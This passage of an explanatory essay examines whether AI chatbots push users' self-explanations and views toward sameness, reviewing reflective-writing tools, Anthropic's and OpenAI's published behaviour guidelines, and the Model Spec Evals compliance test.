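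Sourati and colleagues also cite research suggesting that training after the initial stage mostly changes a model's surface wording, leaving it dependent on what it learned from its original text. They point out that making a model's output more random doesn't restore the lost variety either. Daryani's team therefore proposes that developers first collect more text from other languages and regions. According to USC Dornsife's article, the team also wants developers to consult experts and cultural communities in later training, and to have reviewers judge answers by more than one set of cultural standards. The article reports no tests of these proposals.

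### Tools that ask questions or offer several versions

Another approach is to have the AI ask questions instead of offering explanations. In ExploreSelf, a writing program by Inhwa Song, SoHyun Park and colleagues (2025), a person writes about something they are struggling with. The program then suggests themes from the text and questions about them, and the person decides which to follow. The 19 people who tried it valued this control and felt it led them to think more deeply. A study of that size can't show whether their explanations stayed more distinct from one another than they would have with an ordinary chatbot.

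Questions can also steer people. The prompts in the hero's journey experiments were mostly questions, and they moved people's stories towards a single plot. If a program asked everyone "When did you first feel this way?", many people would probably talk about their childhood.

*The House with a Million Windows* describes a tool that offers several versions of a person's story at once. Users play a traveller who tells the gatekeeper of a strange house a true story of up to 300 words. Inside, they look through three windows, each showing the story in the style of a well-known work of literature. The version based on *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, has witty narration and characters who judge one another too quickly. Users can correct each version and see the rules behind it. At the end, they tell the story again in their own words.

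Forty adults in Britain and Ireland tried it. Their average score on a questionnaire about how much they use stories to understand themselves rose from 4.55 to 4.75. The study had no comparison group, so writing the story twice without the windows might have had the same effect.

The study doesn't report whether users' stories became more alike, but it gives the spread of some scores. One program rated the stories' emotional content, and the retold stories varied more than the originals on all seven of its measures, with the variance for sadness nearly doubling. Another program gave each story a single score from negative to positive. The variance of these scores fell by about 30 per cent, perhaps because many stories moved close to the positive end of the scale. The first program's results give no sign that the tool made everyone's stories converge, but neither program measured the reasons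 people gave for what had happened.

Ten experts in AI and narrative also tried it, and several found the AI's versions clichéd. Some thought the clichés helped, because disagreeing with a version made them think harder about what had really happened. One said it had helped them find their own voice "in opposition to famous others". People may find it easier to disagree with an AI imitating Jane Austen than with one that sounds like a sensible friend.

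Offering several versions may also make people more willing to use what the AI writes. A participant in *Rewriting the Self*, whose tool produced a single new version of each person's story, said she would reject one fixed solution but would be more receptive if the AI gave her several. If that is common, a tool with several versions could show people more varied accounts, which would reduce convergence, but also lead them to give those accounts more weight, which would increase it.

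### What developers say about influencing many people

Few people will use these research tools, so the large companies' aims for their own chatbots matter more. The clearest statement on convergence is in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic writes that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society". The company wants Claude to help people reason well and to avoid contributing to excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views".

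Anthropic also recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and treat its reply as a policy for all of them. The company's examples are mostly about danger, such as a question about which household chemicals produce toxic gas, but the exercise works just as well for personal questions. Suppose 1,000 people ask why they pull away from partners, and 400 are afraid of closeness, 300 are grieving and 300 are exhausted. "You are afraid of closeness" is the best single guess about any one of them, but giving everyone that answer would mislead 600 people. Asking first about recent losses and working hours would help far more of them.

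OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a 2025 revision, emphasized people's freedom to explore and debate ideas. A later version of the *Model Spec* also rules out using OpenAI's models for large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

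These rules deal mainly with attempts to push people towards a view. But a million users could come to explain themselves through "avoidant attachment" without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it, and without the chatbot telling any of them anything false or manipulative.

OpenAI's aim of making its models respond consistently to similar prompts could add to convergence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for having explicit rules, including that detailed guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts" and makes a model's behaviour easier to understand. This consistency is valuable when two people ask about a drug overdose, but it is less obviously good when two people with very different lives send the same short message about a break-up.

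Reducing sycophancy may have a similar side effect. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid empty validation, and this probably gives users more honest answers. But always agreeing with people preserves their differences, while challenging their views could make them more alike unless the chatbot learns enough about each person to challenge them in different ways.

### Whether anyone has tested these aims

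OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and accepts that its models don't fully meet it. To measure how close they come, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the document. They had GPT-5 Thinking grade each model's replies from 1 to 7 and counted a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking may have benefited from grading its own replies, although the researchers checked the grading criteria against human judgements. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight cases by how important or common they are.

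Anthropic tests its models against its constitution too. A third-party guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes an evaluation named Constitutional Adherence, which covers seven groups of principles, including helpfulness and honesty.

Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its chatbot makes users' views or self-explanations more alike. OpenAI's test can't detect this because it grades one reply at a time. If 100 people asked why they pull away from partners and were all told about avoidant attachment, a grader could reasonably approve every reply as kind, honest and plausible. The grader would have to compare the replies to notice the problem.
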